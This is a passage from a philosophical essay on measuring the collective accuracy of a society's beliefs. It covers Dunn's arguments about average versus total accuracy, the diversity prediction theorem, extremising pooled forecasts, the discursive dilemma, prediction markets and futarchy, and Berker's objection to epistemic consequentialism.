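Dunn assumes that each person already has an accuracy score, which can give more weight to important questions and can be negative for someone who is badly mistaken. Averages and totals rank populations of the same size in the same order, but they can disagree when the sizes differ. Philosophers have argued about a similar problem in population ethics, which Greaves and Ord describe in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* as the study of actions that can change who comes into existence.

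Suppose one group has two people with the same high accuracy score, and another has a thousand people with that score and one person just below it. The pair has the higher average, but Dunn thinks it is a mistake to rank the pair higher if accuracy is something to promote. A fairly well-informed newcomer who scores below the average also lowers it, even if the newcomer affects nobody else's beliefs.

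His third objection, which is new, is that the average breaks a principle he proposes called No Simpson. Suppose group X beats group Y on accuracy, and group Z beats group W. The principle says that merging X with Z must then give a more accurate group than merging Y with W.

| | X and Z | Y and W |
|---|---|---|
| First comparison | X: 85 people at 100 | Y: 100 people at 99 |
| Second comparison | Z: 100 people at 50 | W: 100 people at 49 |
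| Average when combined | 73 | 74 |

X and Z each score higher in their own comparison but lower when combined, because a smaller share of their people are high scorers. The name comes from Simpson's paradox, which also occurs in baseball. David Justice had a higher batting average than Derek Jeter in both 1995 (.253 to .250) and 1996 (.321 to .314). Over the two seasons together, Jeter's was higher, .310 to .270, because he did most of his batting in 1996, when both men hit well. Dunn concludes from this that batting average is a poor measure of who hits better, and he draws the same conclusion about average accuracy.

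### Totals and compromises

Adding up the scores instead avoids all three objections, but a large enough population can then reach any total, however little its members know. For example, 200,000 people who each score 1 have twice the total of 1,000 people who each score 100. This is an epistemic version of what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, there is a better one in which a vast number of people have lives barely worth living.

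One compromise is to call a group more accurate only if it has both the higher total and the higher average. This rule leaves too many groups unranked. For example, it doesn't rank a thousand people averaging 100 against about ten people averaging 100.1. It also violates No Simpson.

Another compromise scores small groups roughly by their total accuracy and large groups roughly by their average. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng described, but didn't endorse, a way to do this by multiplying the average by a number that rises with population, but more and more slowly, towards a ceiling. With one such multiplier, which has a ceiling of 10, a hundred people at 3 get a group score of 30.00, and fifty people at 3.01 get 29.94. If both groups double in size with individual scores unchanged, the first still gets 30.00 but the second gets 30.10. So one town could score higher than another, while two towns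 like the first, taken together, scored lower than two like the second. Theodore Sider explored a similar proposal, which orders people from best to least informed and gives each successive person less weight. It can reverse rankings in the same way.

### Two impossibility theorems

Dunn proves that no measure can satisfy every principle that seems attractive. His first theorem shows this for No Simpson and three other principles. Transitivity requires that if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. No Repugnance requires that a group of highly accurate people never rank below a larger group of barely accurate ones. Nominal-Notable requires that, for any one person, some larger group ranks as more accurate even though its members score very slightly lower.

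We can show the conflict by starting with a group of highly accurate people. Nominal-Notable lets us replace each of them with several people who score slightly lower, and No Simpson implies that the resulting group is more accurate overall. Repeating this many times produces an enormous group whose members are barely accurate. By transitivity, this group is more accurate overall than the original, which violates No Repugnance.

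The second theorem drops Nominal-Notable and adds two other principles. Partial Additivity ranks groups of the same size by their totals. Partial Dominance favours a group that is at least as large as its rival if each of its members scores higher than everyone in the rival. These five groups are enough to produce a contradiction:

| Group | People | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 |
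| B | 10 | −10 |
| C | 10 | 101 |
| D | 200 | −9 |
| E | 200 | 1 |

C beats A by Partial Additivity, and D beats B by Partial Dominance, so by No Simpson, C and D together beat A and B together. B and E together have 210 people and a total of 100, while C and D together have 210 people and a total of −790. B and E therefore beat C and D, and by transitivity they also beat A and B. But by No Repugnance, A ranks at least as high as E, and adding B's ten people to both should not change that.

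Dunn avoids both contradictions by giving up No Repugnance. He doesn't mention that his total also violates Partial Dominance, since D has a total of −1,800 and B has −100. The total seems right here, because 200 misinformed people are a bigger problem than ten who are slightly more misinformed. So the second theorem is less troubling than the first, because it relies on Partial Dominance, which we have good reason to reject anyway.

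### Dunn's defence of the total

Dunn first argues that avoiding the repugnant conclusion has worse consequences than accepting it. Suppose ten people score 100 and a thousand score 1, and a reform brings everyone to 2. The ten lose 98 points each and the thousand gain one each. Dunn argues that anyone who ranks ten people at 98 above a thousand people at 1 must think the loss outweighs the gain, and so must oppose the reform. Yet the reform raises both the total, from 2,000 to 2,020, and the average.

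This argument assumes that gains and losses within a group must have the same relative importance as the scores of whole groups. The average is a counterexample, because it is higher for ten people at 98 than for a thousand at 1, and the reform also raises it. The argument therefore gives no reason to reject the average, though Dunn has other objections to it.

Dunn also argues that the epistemic repugnant conclusion isn't really repugnant if the bar for a positive score is high enough. If people score above zero as soon as they have one more true belief than false ones, the enormous group is barely doing better than guessing. But if only people who are doing quite well score above zero, the enormous group consists of reasonably well-informed people, and preferring it to a small group of experts no longer seems absurd. Dunn accepts that some people could end up with negative scores. A free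 press, for instance, may leave most people reasonably well informed and a few taken in by conspiracy theories, and we don't usually think this makes a free press bad for knowledge.

Raising the zero point creates a problem, which Talbot's *Repugnant Accuracy* identifies for one person's beliefs. If a credence in a truth has positive value only above 0.9, adding enough credences of 0.89 makes someone's beliefs worse than adding one completely confident error would. The same problem arises when people are added to a population. If zero is at 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, a hundred newcomers at 89 lower a town's total by 100, while one newcomer who is wrong about everything lowers it by only 90. Lowering the zero point reduces this problem but makes the repugnant conclusion harder to accept.

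### The same problem within one mind

In *Epistemic Expansions*, Carr had already found that simple ways of adding up the accuracy of one person's credences lead to a kind of repugnant conclusion. In Pettigrew's example, Phoebe has very accurate credences in a million propositions. Daphne has credences in the same million propositions and 999 million more, but each of hers is only slightly more accurate than inaccurate. If the value of someone's beliefs is the sum of their accuracy, Daphne's could be worth more than Phoebe's. Pettigrew accepts the repugnant conclusion because he thinks the ways of avoiding it are just as implausible.

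Talbot rejects this conclusion. He thinks someone who has only the faintest inkling of whether there is a particle at each of many arbitrary places and times is obviously worse off than someone who knows all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire, however many places and times there are. Averaging accuracy across each person's opinions would give the same verdict, but it would also imply that an omniscient person is no better off than someone who is certain of one truth and has no other opinions. Talbot instead gives accuracy on boring questions little or no value. He points out that ethicists can't similarly decide that some people's lives hardly count, and it seems that a measure of a society's beliefs can't discount people in this way either.

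Giving everyone the same survey questions avoids the problem that arises within one mind, because nobody can raise their score by having opinions about more things. The problem would return if respondents could skip questions and the survey averaged only their answers, since someone could then get a perfect score by answering only one easy question.

### When the population stays the same

Much of this dispute disappears when the same people belong to the population before and after a change. The average is then the total divided by a constant, so the two rise or fall together. Moving the zero point shifts the before and after scores by the same amount, so it can't affect whether the population has improved.

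Olsson (2015), in *Answers to 5 Questions in Social Epistemology*, describes Laputa, a computer simulation in which inquirers investigate a yes-or-no question, tell each other what they believe once they are confident enough, and update their credences by Bayes' rule. Laputa scores a network by how much its members' average credence in the truth changes. To evaluate a practice, such as trusting other people to a certain degree, it can generate thousands of random networks that follow the practice and average their scores. Each network keeps the same members during a run, so using total credence instead of the average would not change whether that run counted as an improvement.

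The average can still violate No Simpson in a fixed population if people move between its parts. Suppose two schools have ten pupils each, with average scores of 80 at West and 40 at East, and a pupil who scores 60 moves from West to East. West's average rises to about 82 and East's to about 42, but the average for all twenty pupils is still 60. No Simpson would require the twenty to have become more accurate, although nobody has learned anything. A more natural explanation is that each school's before and after averages cover different sets of pupils, so they never showed that anyone had improved. Dunn would instead blame the average, but acknowledges that it satisfies No Simpson when the groups in each comparison are the same size.

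When populations do change in size, the total can be seriously misleading. Suppose that 70,000 Indiana students averaged 60 before the new standards and 60,000 averaged 65 after them. The total would fall from 4.2 million to 3.9 million, so the standards would look like a failure even though the typical student knew more. Averages can mislead too, because a town's average rises when its worst-informed residents leave. The average is still better for tracking whether a society's beliefs are improving, provided that researchers follow the same people or adjust for changes in who lives there. Dunn's case for the total is stronger for decisions that affect how many people there will be, but surveys of public knowledge are rarely meant to inform those decisions.

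### Who holds the errors

Neither the average nor the total of people's accuracy scores depends on how evenly the scores are spread. Dunn defends this feature. He grants that unequal welfare may well make a population worse, but doubts that unequal accuracy is bad in itself from an epistemic point of view.

The scoring rule affects how a measure treats disagreement on a single question. Suppose everyone in one town has a credence of 0.8 in a true flood warning, while in another town 80% are certain it is true and 20% are certain it is false. Both towns average 0.8 on the linear score, but the average Brier penalty is 0.04 in the first town and 0.20 in the second, because the Brier score squares errors and so penalises large ones more heavily.

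Even the Brier score would be the same for the divided town as for a town where everyone had a credence of about 0.55. If residents leave whenever they think a flood is more likely than not, everyone in this unsure town escapes, while a fifth of the divided town stays behind. If they leave only at a credence of 0.6 or higher, nobody in the unsure town leaves, and the divided town is much safer.

An average also doesn't show whether the same people are wrong every time. Suppose a survey asks a thousand residents ten questions, and 800 get each one right. The errors could be spread evenly, so that everybody gets two questions wrong, or the same 200 people could get all ten wrong. The average is 80% either way. In the second case, though, 200 people would be making decisions about their health, money and votes with no correct answers to rely on, and if they mostly talk to each other, their friends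 couldn't correct them. This matters even if Dunn is right that inequality is not an epistemic fault in itself, because people also need accurate beliefs to act on. A measure of collective truth should therefore report the accuracy of the worst-informed tenth or fifth of the population alongside the average.

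## Merging many beliefs into one public judgement

A population's average score shows how well its members are doing individually. But councils, juries and forecasting firms usually need a single answer, so they merge their members' beliefs and act on the result. The simplest method is to average everyone's credence, which statisticians call linear pooling. Unless all members have the same credence, the average credence always has a lower Brier penalty than the members do on average, as it did for Goldman's Group 1.

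### The diversity prediction theorem

Let xᵢ be one person's credence, m the average credence, and y the truth (1 or 0). Each person's error is the distance from the group average plus the average's own error:

xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (xᵢ − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − y). When we average this over everyone, the last term vanishes, because the distances above and below the average cancel. Rearranging the rest gives

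squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the beliefs

Both of Goldman's groups fit:

| | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.275 | 0.0725 | 0.2025 |
| Group 2 | 0.075 | 0.0125 | 0.0625 |

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the diversity prediction theorem and shortens it to "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to groups of AI forecasters and credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994).

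Averaging helps when the penalty gets steeper as a credence moves away from the truth. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that, under almost any measure of error with this shape, the average answer does better than a randomly chosen answer does on average. On the logarithmic score, for instance, the members of Group 1 have an average penalty of 0.75, while their average credence has a penalty of 0.60. Averaging gains nothing on the linear score because its penalty rises at a constant rate.

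*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the theorem does not imply that a group is more accurate than most of its members. If three people have a credence of 0.9 in a true claim and a fourth has 0.1, the average is 0.7, which is less accurate than three of the four. On a yes-or-no claim, the average can never be more accurate than the best member, because the truth is 0 or 1 and all credences err in the same direction. Guesses about a quantity, such as the weight of an ox, can fall on both sides of the truth, so their errors can cancel out.

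Nor does it follow that a group should look for more varied opinions. If a fifth person joins Group 2 with a credence of 0.1, the variance rises from 0.0125 to about 0.078. But the average squared error rises by more, from 0.075 to 0.222, so the squared error of the average more than doubles, to about 0.144. (Page's other well-known argument for diversity, a model he built with Lu Hong, is about how groups search for solutions, not how they average estimates.)

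Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether variety in students' guesses makes their average more accurate. The average guess was 1.8% too low for the length of a paper strip, 16.5% too low for the number of candies in a jar, and 28.4% too low for the number of pages in a book. They then drew thousands of random groups from these guesses and found almost no relation between how varied a group was and how accurate its average was. They describe this as disagreeing with the theorem, but the theorem is an identity, so no data can contradict it. Their results are only weak evidence against the advice people draw from it, because all the groups came from the same pool of students.

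Larger groups weren't always more accurate either. Five random guesses about the candies had a 14% chance of averaging within 5% of the truth, but the average of twenty or more was less likely to be that close than a single student's guess. The students tended to guess low, so the average of a larger group was more reliably too low.

The theorem also shows how a population can improve on one score while getting worse on the other. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) uses it to split any change in people's average squared error into the change in the group's error and the change in variance. If Group 1's members talk and all settle on 0.5, their average penalty falls from 0.275 to 0.25, but the penalty for their average credence rises from 0.2025 to 0.25.

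### Why calibrated people form an underconfident average

Averaging can also give the wrong probability when people have separate evidence, even if each person is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two people each receive a report on it that is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Each is calibrated if they hold a credence of 0.7 after a favourable report and 0.3 after an unfavourable one. If both reports are favourable, the odds are 0.7 × 0.7 to 0.3 × 0.3, or 49 to 9, so the claim is about 84% likely, but the average of the two credences is still 0.7.

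| Reports | How often | Average credence | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 29% | 0.7 | 84% |
| Split | 42% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both unfavourable | 29% | 0.3 | 16% |

Gneiting and Ranjan credit Stephen Hora with proving in 2004 that an average of two different calibrated forecasts of a quantity is uncalibrated. They extended the result to yes-or-no claims in 2010. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves it for any weighted average that gives weight to at least two differing calibrated forecasts. Such an average is also underconfident, meaning too close to the base rate (how often claims of that sort are true).

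Averaging people's probability estimates can give a result that is too close to the base rate. Each person starts from the base rate and moves away from it as far as their own evidence justifies. Independent evidence should add up, but averaging only averages these movements. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) describes this as counting the starting point twice.

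In the example, each person alone expects a Brier penalty of 0.21, and averaging their reports reduces it to 0.193. All of that improvement comes from cases where the two people disagree. When they agree, their reports have zero variance and averaging doesn't help, even though agreement between independent reports is good evidence. Combining the evidence properly would reduce the penalty to 0.181.

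Averaging people's credences can miss everything they know as a group. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and two people each see a different one. Each has a credence of 0.5 that the tosses match, so the average is also 0.5, but together they have seen enough to be certain whether they match. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) uses an equivalent case to show that no rule for combining credences works for every pattern of evidence. The two people need to tell each other what they saw, as the FBI's agents needed to before 11 September.

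### When to extremise

Forecasters often correct an average by extremising it, which means moving it further from the base rate. If the base rate is one half, one formula is

extremised credence = xᵃ / (xᵃ + (1 − x)ᵃ)

where x is the average credence. Setting a to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 2 turns 0.7 into 0.84, the right answer for the two people with independent reports.

When the base rate is not 50%, pushing the average forecast towards the nearer of 0 and 1 can make it worse. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 0.30. The forecasters have seen something that makes rain more likely than usual, so the average should be moved up, not down towards 0. If two of them reached 0.30 on independent evidence, the combined forecast should be about 0.42.

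How much more extreme a combined credence should be than the individual ones depends on how much evidence people share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket with a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it land heads, so each has a credence of 2/3 that it is the two-headed coin. If they saw the same flip, the combined credence should stay at 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it should be 4/5. Someone who knows only the two forecasters' credences can't tell which answer is right.

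Mistaking shared evidence for independent evidence gets more dangerous as the group grows. Ten neighbours might all have a credence of 0.7 because they read the same newspaper story. Treating them as ten independent sources would wrongly raise the combined credence to 0.9998. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that shared evidence reduces how much an average should be extremised, and can even justify moving it back towards the base rate.

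Overconfidence is another reason to be cautious about extremising. Gneiting and Ranjan show that averaging tends to spread a forecast out, which helps explain why it works well for forecasters who are too sure of themselves. Extremising would undo some of that correction. Extremising is most useful for a large group of experts who use different sources, and the case for using it on a public that gets its news from a few outlets seems weak.

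Neyman and Roughgarden calculate at least how much of the group's evidence each method captures when estimating a quantity. They measure this as the share of the best possible improvement over the base rate that the method achieves. They assume, roughly, that each extra person's evidence adds less than the last person's.

| | Random person | Average | Extremised average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 50% | 71% | 76% |
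| Seven people | 14% | 25% | 31% |

Extremising requires knowing the base rate, and without it no method can do much better than averaging. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review fifty years of research in *Forecast combinations* and conclude that simple averages are hard to beat in practice too, partly because estimating cleverer weights from past data introduces new errors.

*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, a recent preprint by Wang (2026), attributes the collective miscalibration to the scoring rule. It studies separately trained AI models, each graded by its own Brier score. Wang assumes that every model is calibrated, that their credences are positively correlated, and that the probability of the event, given all the credences, equals their average. Wang derives from this that a model's best report differs from its credence, and that the best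 reports are too low for events with a base rate below one half. The proof covers two models, and Wang conjectures that the result extends to more. In a simulation with five models, the share of events missed rose from 2.8% to 20.3%.

These assumptions contradict each other. If a model is calibrated, its credence is already its best report. The preprint also assumes that differing calibrated credences can have a calibrated average, which Satopää and Ungar's theorem rules out. On real records of attacks on computer networks, the combined models missed 1.0% of attacks under Brier scoring and 0.9% under Wang's preferred rule, which rewards a model for improving the group's answer. Hora's result already explains why calibrated forecasters can produce a miscalibrated average, and it gives no reason to stop using the Brier score for individuals.

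### The discursive dilemma

Merging yes-or-no verdicts on connected claims causes a different problem. For example, three councillors might have to decide whether a factory has made the town's water unsafe. They agree that the water is unsafe if and only if solvent has reached it and the amount is harmful.

| | Solvent has reached the water | The amount is harmful | The water is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
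| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bram | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can always give a complete and consistent set of verdicts if it accepts any consistent opinions, counts everyone equally, and decides every claim in the same way from people's opinions on that claim alone.

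Averaging credences avoids the inconsistency. If the councillors are all certain of their answers, their average credences are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which obey the laws of probability. The inconsistency appears only when someone converts each average into a yes or a no.

A council that needs a verdict can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion directly. If each councillor has an independent 70% chance of being right about each premise, the council's chances of reaching the right conclusion are:

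| Which premises are true | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% |
| Only one | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the premises detects unsafe water more often, while voting on the conclusion raises fewer false alarms. Voting on the premises seems preferable when people may be drinking solvent. The figures depend on voters making independent errors, as does Condorcet's jury theorem about majority votes.

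A survey that graded the town's majority answers could have the same problem. If all three claims were true and the public thought like these councillors, the majority would be right about two of them but wrong about whether to drink the water.

### Prediction markets

Prediction markets merge beliefs through trade. A typical contract pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.8 expects to profit by buying below 80 cents, and someone with a credence of 0.5 expects to profit by selling above 50 cents. The price settles where the amount people want to buy equals the amount they want to sell, and observers read a price of 70 cents as a credence of about 0.7.

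Richer traders have more influence. In a standard model, where everyone bets to make their wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, the price is the average of their credences, weighted by wealth. If one trader has $900 and a credence of 0.6, and another has $100 and a credence of 0.9, the price is 63 cents. This would be an ordinary linear pool if traders ignored the price, but they can learn from it.

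In a kind of market designed by the economist Robin Hanson, anyone may change the current price and is paid the resulting improvement in the logarithmic score. Suppose the price starts at 0.5 and the two people with independent reports take turns. The first has a favourable report and moves the price to 0.7. The second sees the move, works out that the first report was favourable, adds her own favourable report and moves the price to 0.84. If she had read the same report as the first person, she would have left the price at 0.7. The final price is right in both cases, provided traders know whether their evidence overlaps.

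*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, gives the best direct comparison of markets with averaging. In a tournament on forecasting world events, the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in markets or to state their credences in polls. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. So markets seem to be one good way to fix the faults of averaging, but not the only one.

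Evidence from the 2024 American presidential campaign is less favourable. In *Prediction Markets?*, Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. Prices favoured the correct outcome in 93% of markets on the PredictIt exchange, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, which handled far more money than PredictIt. These percentages are a poor way to rank the exchanges, because each asked different questions and the percentages ignore how high the price of the favoured outcome was. More worryingly, prices for the same contract differed between exchanges, a gap that well-informed traders should have closed.

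Markets with few traders, known as thin markets, are even less reliable. A price may be weeks old, and one large order can move it a long way. Prices are least reliable for questions about the distant future, because a trader who spots a small pricing error on an event ten years away has to tie up money for a decade to profit from it.

Someone might also move a price on purpose, for example to make a candidate look like a winner. Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders in a laboratory market to push the price up, and found that prices were no less accurate, because the other traders allowed for the bias. Traders on real exchanges may adjust more slowly. In 2012 one trader on Intrade lost several million dollars backing Mitt Romney for president. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi thought his trading was consistent with manipulation. Romney's price on Intrade stayed above his price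 on Betfair, a rival exchange.

### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), Hanson argues that democracies fail largely because they are bad at gathering information. He proposes a form of government called futarchy, in which voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, and market estimates of which policies would raise it would determine which become law.

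Each proposal would have two markets in an asset whose payoff depends on measured welfare. Trades in one would count only if the proposal became law, and trades in the other only if it did not. The exchange would cancel the trades in whichever market didn't apply and return the money. If the price were 62 with the law and 60 without it, the law would pass.

These prices can mislead because they reflect what traders expect to accompany a policy as well as what they expect it to cause. If a town builds flood barriers only when its engineers privately expect a flood, traders should predict more damage with a barrier than without one, even though barriers reduce damage. Deciding by price alone would remove much of this problem, but it would return whenever officials could delay or veto a proposal using information that traders lacked. Mistakes about rejected proposals would also be hard to detect,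 because the exchange cancels bets on them. And a company that stood to gain billions from a law could afford to lose a lot of money moving the price in a thinly traded market.

Futarchy wouldn't require citizens to have accurate beliefs about policy. A town where most people thought the river was harmless could still build the right barrier if a few well-funded traders understood the danger. But the residents would remain wrong about the river, and they might leave flood deaths out of the welfare measure because they didn't expect any.

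## Which truths count, and what they may be traded against

If a measure counted every true belief equally, people could raise the score by memorising a telephone directory. Someone who learned 500 numbers would gain 500 true beliefs, perhaps more than from months of following the news. *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (Berker, 2013) gives the example of the phone number of the 323rd person listed in a defunct directory for Wichita, Kansas. Nobody seems to have a reason to learn that number for its own sake.

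It is not even clear how to count beliefs. Someone who believes that her town has exactly 1,000 residents presumably also believes that it has fewer than 1,001, fewer than 1,002 and so on, so this one belief would give her infinitely many true beliefs.

A survey avoids the infinity by asking a fixed list of questions, but the list then acts as a set of weights. Three questions about football and one about vaccines give football three times the weight. Stating the weights openly gives

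weighted accuracy = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where a₁ is the population's average accuracy on the first question and w₁ is that question's weight.

### Interest, significance and consequences

Goldman and the epistemologist William Alston both limit the truths that matter to those of interest or importance to us. This excludes the Wichita phone directory, but people can't be interested in a question that has never occurred to them. Residents don't wonder how much solvent is safe to drink until someone suspects it has reached the water supply. Weighting truths by interest would also make celebrity divorces count for a lot.

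Philip Kitcher argues in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that scientists look for significant truths, not truths in general, and that no truth is significant apart from human purposes and a community's inquiries. He compares science to map-making. A geological map and an underground railway map can both be accurate, but which one is worth drawing depends on what people want to do. A fact about a fruit fly's genes can matter because it helps answer other questions people care about, such as how embryos develop.

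Kitcher's test for a research agenda is whether representatives of different viewpoints would choose it after learning what the research could offer and listening to each other. He offers this as an ideal for judging real institutions. He was writing about what scientists should study, but the same test could apply to the choice of survey questions.

A third approach weights each question by the total cost of mistakes about it. If 1,000 people must decide whether to flee a flood, and a mistake costs each of them £10,000 on average, the question gets a weight of 10 million. The question of the universe's age gets a weight of zero, because nobody's decision depends on it. The flood question would also get zero if the police were going to evacuate everyone regardless. This approach suits people who want accuracy only as a means to other ends, but it gives no weight to curiosity, which Goldman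 also valued.

A proper score remains proper only if each question has a single weight, fixed in advance, that applies whatever the answer turns out to be. Staying for a real flood, for example, is usually worse than fleeing a false alarm, but tripling the Brier penalty only when the flood comes would make the score improper. Someone with a credence of 0.4 would then minimise her expected penalty by stating 0.67.

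### Two towns, two rankings

Suppose a survey asks people in the towns of Aldham and Burley about four true claims. One set of weights for the claims reflects how curious people say they are about each one, and the other reflects how much being wrong about it would harm them.

| | Right in Aldham | Right in Burley | Interest weight | Consequence weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The river is likely to flood this winter | 50% | 90% | 10 | 60 |
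| The new vaccine is safe | 60% | 80% | 20 | 40 |
| The universe is about 14 billion years old | 90% | 40% | 40 | 0 |
| Monks founded the town | 80% | 50% | 30 | 0 |
| **Score with interest weights** | **77%** | **56%** | | |
| **Score with consequence weights** | **54%** | **86%** | | |

Both sets of weights are defensible, and they rank the towns in opposite orders. Equal weights put Aldham slightly ahead, by 70% to 65%.

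Someone has to choose the weights, and more data about the residents' accuracy can't settle what they should be. A statistics office could set them, but it would be making a political decision. Residents could vote on them, but half of Aldham doesn't expect a flood and would see little reason to give the flood question a weight of 60. Their errors would then affect the standard used to measure those errors. Kitcher's requirement that people learn about the options first would help, although whoever taught them would have a lot of influence.

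Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing the result for each question and saying which weights would change the ranking. Suppose the two practical questions have the same weight as each other, and so do the other two. Burley then leads whenever the practical pair gets more than about 57% of the total weight. A town that did better on all four questions would lead whatever the weights.

### Rational ignorance and knowing whom to ask

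These weights assume that every resident should know the same things, but learning takes time. Anthony Downs gave the standard account of rational ignorance in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose a voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would be worth £5,000 to her. Finding out which candidate is better is then worth at most half a penny to her, so she may sensibly spend the evening on something else. But if a million residents would each gain £5,000, her finding out is worth up to £5,000 to all of them together, so the electorate can lose far more from her ignorance than she does.

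Other ignorance does a society little harm, because people can rely on each other. If it takes 200 hours to learn enough chemistry to judge whether water is safe, teaching everyone in a town of a thousand would take 200,000 hours. Training five chemists, and having everyone else spend an hour learning how to reach them and why to trust them, would take about 2,000. A town that did this would score badly on a chemistry survey, but its residents could be just as safe. An average of individual scores doesn't capture this division of expertise, just as it didn't for Dunn's two vaccine laboratories.

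A better test for such a town might be to give residents a day to find out whether their water is safe, then ask them what they believe. This would measure whether they can find an expert, recognise one and accept the answer. It would still miss the risk that the chemists are wrong, which would make everyone who relies on them wrong too. Residents also need to know that water can be contaminated, or they won't think to ask.

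Standard surveys of political knowledge rarely test any of this. They ask, for example, which party has more seats in the House of Representatives, or how large a majority Congress needs to override a presidential veto. The American political scientist Arthur Lupia objects in *Uninformed* (2016) that people who write such questions seldom show that knowing the answers helps voters do anything they need to do. A voter who does not know the veto rule may still choose the candidate who would better serve her aims.

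Lupia had evidence for this from California, where voters in 1988 faced five complicated, competing proposals on insurance reform. *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) reports a survey of people who had just voted. Those who knew little about the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry wanted voted much like the best-informed voters. The shortcut worked only for people who knew the industry's position, and voting like well-informed people isn't necessarily voting correctly. Some standard questions may also be more useful than they look, because voters who don't know which party controls the legislature can't reliably hold that party responsible for what it does. But Lupia's demand is reasonable that anyone who claims a fact matters for voting should be able to show that people who know it vote differently from otherwise similar people who don't.

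His criticism has less force for someone who values true belief for its own sake. Such a person could want citizens to understand their constitution even if that understanding never changed a vote.

### Berker's objection

In any weighted average, gains on some questions can make up for losses on others. The philosopher Selim Berker thinks this kind of trade-off discredits theories that base what people should believe on how much true belief would result.

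Berker's main example goes back to Roderick Firth. After long thought, a scientist has concluded that God doesn't exist. She wants a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and she is such a bad liar that she can get it only by coming to believe. With the money she would make discoveries that gave her many new true beliefs and corrected many false ones. If a justified belief is one that promotes true belief overall, she would apparently be justified in believing in God. Berker takes it as obvious that she wouldn't be. He points out that counting only important truths doesn't help, because her discoveries would be important.

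Berker compares this to a familiar complaint about utilitarianism, that it ignores the separateness of persons. A utilitarian doctor might kill one healthy patient to give the organs to five others. Berker allows that most people accept some trade-offs between people in ethics, but he thinks the "separateness of propositions" has no exceptions, so whether a belief is justified never depends on what it does for someone's beliefs about other things.

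One response is to count only someone's current true beliefs, which excludes the scientist's later discoveries. Berker replies with a case where the gain is immediate. Three claims seem equally plausible but can't all be true, and there is excellent evidence that only one is false. Someone who gives up on the puzzle and goes on believing all three has two true beliefs and one false one. Suspending judgement would leave her with none, which looks worse, but Berker thinks she ought to do it.

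The puzzle depends on treating belief as all or nothing. If she can have credences, the Brier score already favours a credence of 2/3 in each claim over certainty, as in Ramsey's toadstool example. Using credences doesn't help with the scientist, whose sacrifice brings its benefit later and on different questions.

### The reliabilist reply

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Adopting a belief to win a grant is not such a process, and Berker accepts that this example does not refute reliabilism.

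Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2014), in *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism*, explain why with another of Berker's cases. A dying mathematician stubbornly believes that he will recover, which makes him more likely to live long enough to finish an important proof. They reply that a process's reliability depends only on the beliefs it directly produces. If I see a book on a shelf and then read it, what I learn from the book doesn't make my eyesight more reliable. Likewise, later theorems can't make stubbornness a reliable way to predict one's own recovery.

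Berker has a harder case for reliabilists. Suppose that whenever someone is asked whether a number is prime, he believes it isn't. He is right for 75% of the numbers up to 100 and about 92% of those up to a million, and his success rate approaches 100% as the range grows. Reliabilists seem to have to say that he is justified in believing that 7 is not prime.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn accept this, provided that he has a mental process used only for this question and is equally likely to face any number. They argue that justified beliefs can be false, that simple rules can work well, and that people may rely on statistics, as when someone believes her car is still outside because thefts are rare in her area. If he also knows that 7 is divisible only by itself and 1, his belief is no longer justified.

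This is a reasonable defence of reliabilism, but it would still leave survey designers with a problem, because a town that used his rule would have zero resolution no matter how justified its beliefs were.

### From one person to a society

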